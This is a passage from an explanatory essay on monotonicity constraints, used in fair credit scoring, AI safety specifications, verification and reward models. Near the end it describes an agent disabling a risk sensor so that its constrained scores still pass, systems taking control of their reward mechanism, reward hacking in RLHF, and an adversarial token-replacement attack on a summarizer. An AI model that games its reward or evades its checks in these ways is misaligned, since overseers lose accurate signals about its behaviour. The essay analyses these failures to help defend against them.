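Adding inputs usually loosens the bound further. Ten independent inputs, each with a largest ratio of 1.5, give a C of about 58. If some kind of record occurs only among richer applicants, no finite C exists. Wang and Gupta think weaker density ratios also explain why their rules narrowed the gaps less with 28 inputs than with two.

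They prove a more encouraging theorem, that replacing a finished model's scores with the nearest monotonic ones can't worsen the parity violation averaged over neighboring groups. But the middle groups cancel out of that average, leaving only the poorest and the richest. With more than two groups, the gap between a pair in the middle can still grow, and in the paper's example one gap grows from 0.85 to 1.2. The theorem also covers only adjustments to a finished table of scores, not a model trained under the constraint from the start.

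A college could satisfy both the rule and parity by raising the poorer applicants' scores to 0.5 and 1.0, which would bring their average to 0.60. It would then have to prefer a poorer applicant over an equally active richer one by 0.3 instead of 0.1. Monotonicity fixes only the direction of that preference, so someone still has to decide its size.

### Choosing the inputs and the directions

Wang and Gupta concede that inputs that look harmless can be highly correlated with sensitive ones and reintroduce discrimination. A funding model might add 0.1 to the score for a poor school and subtract 0.2 for a district where nearly all the schools are poor. It would satisfy the rule on poverty exactly but leave most poor schools worse off. They note that statistical fairness measures also have trouble with indirect discrimination.

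They write that the method works completely only if every relevant input is identified and constrained. In the credit data, for example, a borrower can't be three months overdue in August after being fully paid up in July, so a comparison that changes only August's status describes a person who could not exist. A rule on that one month would protect hardly anyone. With rules on all six months, if one borrower was at least as late as another in every month and the two are otherwise identical, the model must give the first at least as high a predicted risk.

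Someone also has to choose the direction of each constraint, and a wrong choice can make the model's predictions much worse. When Koklev deliberately reversed the constraints on five credit datasets, the average loss of AUC rose from 0.9% to 8.6%. Koklev recommends constraining only inputs whose effect is clear and leaving inputs like age unconstrained, because risk may fall and then rise with age. Koklev's procedure also includes checking that an input's numerical codes run in a meaningful order.

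An unintended rule can easily end up in a model, as the code accompanying Wang and Gupta's paper shows. In a tutorial on the credit experiment, TensorFlow (2020) explains the rule on late payment but applies the same setting to marital status. By the tutorial's labels, the constrained model can never rate a married borrower as safer than a single one with the same payment record. Neither the tutorial nor the paper argues for this rule, and the paper reports a constraint on repayment only.

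Careful people can disagree about which rule is fair, and neither mathematics nor the training data can settle the disagreement. Cole and Williamson (2019), in *Avoiding Resentment Via Monotonic Fairness*, developed a similar idea at the same time, based on what would make a person resent a decision. A person might resent knowing that a worse performance would have brought a better result, which the "no unfair penalization" rule also prevents. They might also resent knowing that they would have got a better result as a member of a different demographic group. Ruling out this second complaint means the score can't depend on group membership at all. The "favor the less fortunate" rule would then be unacceptable wherever poverty counts as such a group, because a richer applicant would have scored higher by being poor.

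### Biased labels and lost accuracy

A rule can also lower measured accuracy when the labels are biased. Wang and Gupta give an invented example of a model that rates résumés by years of experience. The people who rated the training résumés discriminated by age, so the best-fitting curve falls for the most experienced candidates. A curve constrained not to fall is less accurate on test data with the same bias, but that is not a reason to reject the rule.

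The correction is only partial. Where the data slope downward, the closest permitted curve is flat, so a candidate with thirty years of experience gets no more credit than one with twenty. The model could also learn the same age bias from another input, such as year of graduation. Biased data is also a problem for group targets. Cotter and colleagues warn that fairness goals that depend on the training labels are less compelling when those labels can't be trusted.

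When a constraint lowers accuracy, it is hard in practice to tell whether it removed bias or imposed a false rule. Whether a borrower defaulted is a more objective label than a résumé rating, so accuracy losses in credit models are harder to attribute to prejudice. In Koklev's study, these losses were mostly small. In a dataset of 150,000 borrowers, constraining six of ten inputs lowered AUC by 0.1 to 0.2%.

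But AUC measures only ranking, and a lender also needs accurate probabilities. On the Polish company data, where constraints reduced AUC by 2 to 3%, the Brier score (the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities) got about 13% worse.

Tan (2026), in *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring*, agrees with Wang and Gupta. Tan calls the constraint "normative rather than statistical" and treats a model that breaks it as inadmissible, however accurate it is. This standard appears to be stricter than the law. In the companion study, Tan says that supervisors expect risk models to be conceptually sound and explainable, but that applying monotonicity to every raw input is a commitment Tan adopts in the study, "not a regulatory mandate".

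Tan measured how much monotonicity constraints lower a model's score, using records of 458,913 American Express customers. An unconstrained model with 188 inputs scored 0.783 on a metric that combines overall ranking with the share of defaults caught among the riskiest 4%. Its output moved in the wrong direction in 9.1 to 15.2% of tests that raised an input. A model that used only the 87 inputs with a usable direction, all constrained, scored about 0.014 lower than the unconstrained model. A model that used only fifteen constrained summaries scored about 0.090 lower than the unconstrained model. Both drops include the effect of discarding inputs, so they overstate the effect of monotonicity alone.

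Such a strict rule does, however, require leaving out some inputs. Tan excludes trends from the score, even though they are informative, because they are not monotonic in a borrower's past balances. If a model rewarded falling balances, a higher balance last year would make this year's drop look better and could lower the predicted risk. A lender who adopts the strict rule therefore can't reward borrowers for reducing their debts, though many people would consider doing so a matter of fairness too.

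## What shape constraints can and cannot specify in AI safety

The 2020 paper on multidimensional constraints mentions AI safety in a single sentence, where Gupta and colleagues write that shape constraints can "ensure some notions of AI safety, societal norms and deontological ethics" and cite Wang and Gupta. Wang and Gupta deal with fairness and social norms, and conclude that monotonicity constraints are "necessary and useful" for responsible AI but not sufficient. Neither paper discusses how such constraints would apply to more general AI systems.

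A specification states what a system must or must not do. AI safety researchers worry that a system can satisfy its specification and still not do what its designers meant. *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a policy brief from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, compares this problem to King Midas, who got exactly what he wished for. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) lists it among the main reasons to fear advanced AI, because it is hard to write a formal objective for an open-ended task that closely matches what the designers intend.

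### A partial specification

A shape constraint excludes some of the models that training could produce, and the training objective chooses among the rest. Suppose a news site ranks articles with a model trained on clicks, and requires that the score never fall as an article's quality rating rises. The quality rating q and the sensationalism of the headline h both run from 0 to 1, and training arrives at

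score = 0.2q + 0.6h.

A careful article with a rating of 0.9 and a plain headline (h = 0) scores 0.18, while a clickbait article with a rating of 0.3 and the most sensational headline possible scores 0.66. The model still satisfies the constraint everywhere, because the constraint applies only to comparisons between articles with equally sensational headlines.

The site could add range dominance, which requires quality (q) to matter at least as much as the headline (h). Training might then produce the score 0.6q + 0.5h, and the clickbait would still score higher, 0.68 to 0.54. Forbidding the score to rise with h would prevent this particular failure, but the model might gain the same clicks by relying on another input, such as the thumbnail.

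A monotonicity constraint can prevent a model from discounting a bad measurement. If publishers start buying favorable ratings, an unconstrained model might learn that near-perfect ratings are a warning sign. A model that is monotonic in the rating can't learn this, so a bought rating can never lower an article's score.

### No model of the world

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a much more ambitious guarantee, which they call guaranteed safe AI. It has three components. A world model describes how the system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof (or at least a bound on the probability) that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. They point out that without a world model, one can verify only how outputs depend on inputs, not how those outputs affect the world.

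A shape constraint is a rule about how a model's output changes with its inputs. One of Wang and Gupta's examples is an emergency room that scores patients for priority and wants those who have waited longer to go first, if they are otherwise alike. A monotonicity constraint can guarantee that a longer wait never lowers a patient's score. It can't guarantee that nobody waits more than four hours, because that depends on how many patients arrive and how many doctors are on duty. The hospital would need to model both to guarantee a maximum wait.

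A shape constraint involves no predictions about the world, so its guarantee can't fail because a world model was wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if a world model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a policy proved safe over n steps is actually safe with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an ε of 0.001 and 1,000 steps, that lower bound is only about 37%. A shape constraint's guarantee doesn't weaken over time in this way.

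They also rank specifications from 0 to 7 and world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety each would provide. A shape constraint fits level 3 for specifications, which covers hand-written rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalize. The top level for world models uses no world model and instead requires a proof that the specification holds in every possible world. A shape constraint technically meets this standard, but only because it doesn't concern the world at all, so ranking it that high would be misleading.

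Guaranteed safe AI is still mostly a research program. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) presents a vision for the next generation of agents, with world models that are both learned and formally analyzable. It also points to partial results, such as learned models with measurable error.

Monotonicity may have a supporting role in this program. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) uses monotonic networks to learn barrier certificates, which are functions used to prove that a system starting in a safe state will never reach an unsafe one. Such a proof concerns outcomes only because it also uses a description of how the system moves from one state to the next.

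### Guarantees for other kinds of model

An engineer can check that a lattice is monotonic by comparing neighboring parameters, but checking an ordinary neural network is much harder. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) considers networks of ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and leave a positive one unchanged. Checking whether such a network is monotonic is co-NP-complete, so no known method can do it for every network without taking impractically long as networks grow.

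Wurm's proof turns a logical formula into a network g(z) whose output lies between 0 and 1 and is zero everywhere exactly when the formula cannot be true. It then adds an input t, also between 0 and 1, and makes the output ReLU(g(z) − t). As t rises, this output never falls if g is zero everywhere, but it falls to zero wherever g is positive. A program that could check monotonicity in t would therefore also decide whether the formula can be true, a famously hard problem. The result concerns the worst case, so many real networks may still be easy to check. Wurm nevertheless regards building monotonicity into the design as a reasonable response.

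The simplest such design, which Archer and Wang used in 1993, allows no negative weights. With ReLU units, this makes the function convex as well as monotonic. Its slope can never decrease, so the network can't represent diminishing returns. Other units avoid this problem. For instance, *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* adds units that take maxima and proves that the resulting networks can approximate monotonic functions in general.

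Nolte, Kitouni and Williams (2023), in *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks*, allow negative weights but limit their size, so that the slope of the network g in any input stays between −λ and λ. They then add λ times each constrained input:

f(x) = g(x) + λ · (sum of the constrained inputs).

The model f is a network g plus λ times each constrained input. Weight limits keep the slope of g in each of these inputs between −λ and λ, so the slope of f lies between 0 and 2λ. If λ is 1 and g falls by 0.3 per unit, f rises by 0.7. The added term, which first appeared in *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks* (2021), guarantees monotonicity even outside the training range. The engineer has to choose λ, which also limits how steeply f can rise. ReLU units lose too much flexibility under the weight limits, so Nolte and colleagues use units that sort their inputs instead.

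Physicists developed the method for the LHCb experiment at CERN, which has to decide in real time which particle collisions to keep. They couldn't train a model on undiscovered particles, so they built in the rule that more extreme events are more interesting. This is a good use of a shape constraint because it sets a policy for cases that no training data could cover. The rule also favors some uninteresting background events that have extreme values. But the experiment discards rejected events permanently, so keeping some background events is better than losing a discovery.

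Nolte and colleagues also describe two ways to get the guarantee that a training penalty alone does not provide. Engineers can retrain with increasingly heavy penalties until a solver certifies the network, or they can have a solver look for violations each time the network makes a prediction and correct the output. Both can be very slow, as Wurm's result would suggest.

Overman, Vallon and Bayati (2024), in *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control*, start from a finished model that the user can't retrain. They treat monotonicity as a form of alignment and cite Wang and Gupta for its importance to fairness and social norms. Their method puts a band around each prediction, from f(x) − λ₋ to f(x) + λ₊, and uses a separate calibration dataset to choose the widths. The model fails the test on a case if changing the constrained input moves the band entirely to the wrong side of the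 original band. The user sets the allowed failure rate.

They tried this on 9,568 records from a power plant, where predicted output should fall as the exhaust vacuum reading rises. The table gives averages over 30 random splits of the data.

| Model | Failed monotonicity tests | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 75% | 10.19 |
| Adjusted, 10% failures allowed | 10% | 10.47 |
| Adjusted, 5% failures allowed | 5% | 11.42 |
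| Adjusted, 1% failures allowed | 1% | 14.46 |
| Trained with the constraint | 0% | 16.21 |

The adjusted models were more accurate than the constrained one, a result Overman and colleagues call fortuitous. But the adjustment gives a much weaker assurance and is not a shape constraint by Gupta and colleagues' definition. It ensures only that, with high probability over the choice of calibration data, the band contains some function that is close to monotonic. This assumes that new cases resemble the calibration data, and the individual predictions a user would act on can still break the rule.

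Overman and colleagues also prove that, for a simplified neural network, increasing the model's size doesn't remove the need for such corrections if the training labels contain a bias that conflicts with the desired property. A model with enough parameters learns the bias, and more data of the same kind doesn't help. This supports stating the rule explicitly, though the proof covers only the simplified network.

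### Text, images and agents

All these methods assume that increasing an input has a clear meaning. Wang and Gupta concede that their approach doesn't directly apply to unordered inputs such as addresses, photos and voice signals. The same is true of text, since one prompt isn't simply larger than another.

Engineers can sometimes create the ordered input that a monotonicity constraint needs. *veriFIRE* (2026) describes checks on a neural network that detects wildfires in images. For each pair of a background and a target, the engineers add a layer that turns a single number, the intensity scaling, into an image. A standard verifier can then check whether the detector responds monotonically as that number rises. The check covers every intensity in the chosen range, but only for that background and target, so passing it for thousands of pairs wouldn't guarantee that the detector responds monotonically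 for a new pair.

Cooper, Nadali and colleagues (2026), in *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models*, base their constraints on an ordering of meanings. They argue, for example, that adding safety instructions to a prompt should not make a model's internal representation of it less constrained. They choose directions in the model's activations that track such differences and make the feed-forward layers monotonic along them. They leave the attention layers, which combine information from different words, unconstrained so that the model can still handle negation and exceptions. The whole model is therefore not monotonic, and they don't claim that it is.

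A stronger rule would be hard to justify. Adding "not" to a sentence should often reverse the response, so a language model whose output could only move in one direction as the prompt grew would be useless.

They tested the idea on T5-small, a language model with about 60 million parameters, by replacing up to five tokens in each text it had to summarize. These attacks worsened performance by more than 10% in 63% of cases for an ordinary fine-tuned model and in 19% of cases for the partly monotonic one. Summary quality fell only slightly, from 25.0 to 24.2 on a standard measure of overlap with reference summaries.

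The drop is large, but the attack uses the model's gradients to pick its replacements, and Cooper and colleagues' explanation for the drop is that monotonic layers can weaken those gradients. An attack that didn't use gradients might succeed more often. The experiments also measured damage to summaries, so they provide little evidence about whether the method would stop a user from prompting a model to do something dangerous.

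Agents add another difficulty because their actions affect their later inputs. Suppose an agent scores possible actions, and a shape constraint prevents the score from rising as the estimated risk rises. The agent could still switch off the sensor that supplies the estimate. Every later score would satisfy the constraint while the real risk went up. Dalrymple and colleagues raise a similar concern that systems trained on human feedback might maximize their reward by taking control of the mechanism that provides it.

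### Constraining the score instead

Shape constraints could apply to the score used to train a language model rather than to the text it writes. Developers often train language models with a reward model, which gives each response a score that the language model learns to maximize. Separate models could rate each response for accuracy and harm, and a small lattice could combine the ratings into a score that never falls when the accuracy rating rises and never rises when the harm rating rises. The lattice's inputs would have names and a clear order, so the guarantee would hold for every combination of ratings.

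*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that a reward model can fit human preferences well and still fail once a language model is trained to maximize it. The training can push responses into regions where the reward model had little data, and an unconstrained combination of ratings might start rewarding harm there. The lattice would prevent that, but it would not correct errors in the ratings themselves. If the language model finds harmful responses that the harm model rates as harmless, they will get high scores.

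*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) comes close to such a design. The reward is a sum of non-negative factors with non-negative weights, so raising a factor can never lower the reward. Duan and colleagues don't present this as a monotonicity constraint, and nobody names the factors or decides in advance what they mean, because a language model infers them from the response. One factor could track length, which reward models often overvalue, and the design would then enforce that mistake. Duan and colleagues report less reward hacking, but their method also keeps most factors near zero and models uncertainty, so the improvement may not come from the non-negative weights.

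A simpler approach constrains only the final score. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) recommends passing the reward through a curve that rises quickly and then levels off, which weakens the incentive to pursue extreme scores. In its experiments, a lower ceiling on the reward reduced reward hacking and improved the responses' win rate. But an increasing curve never reverses the order of two responses, so if the reward model scores the worse one higher, the curve can't correct the error.
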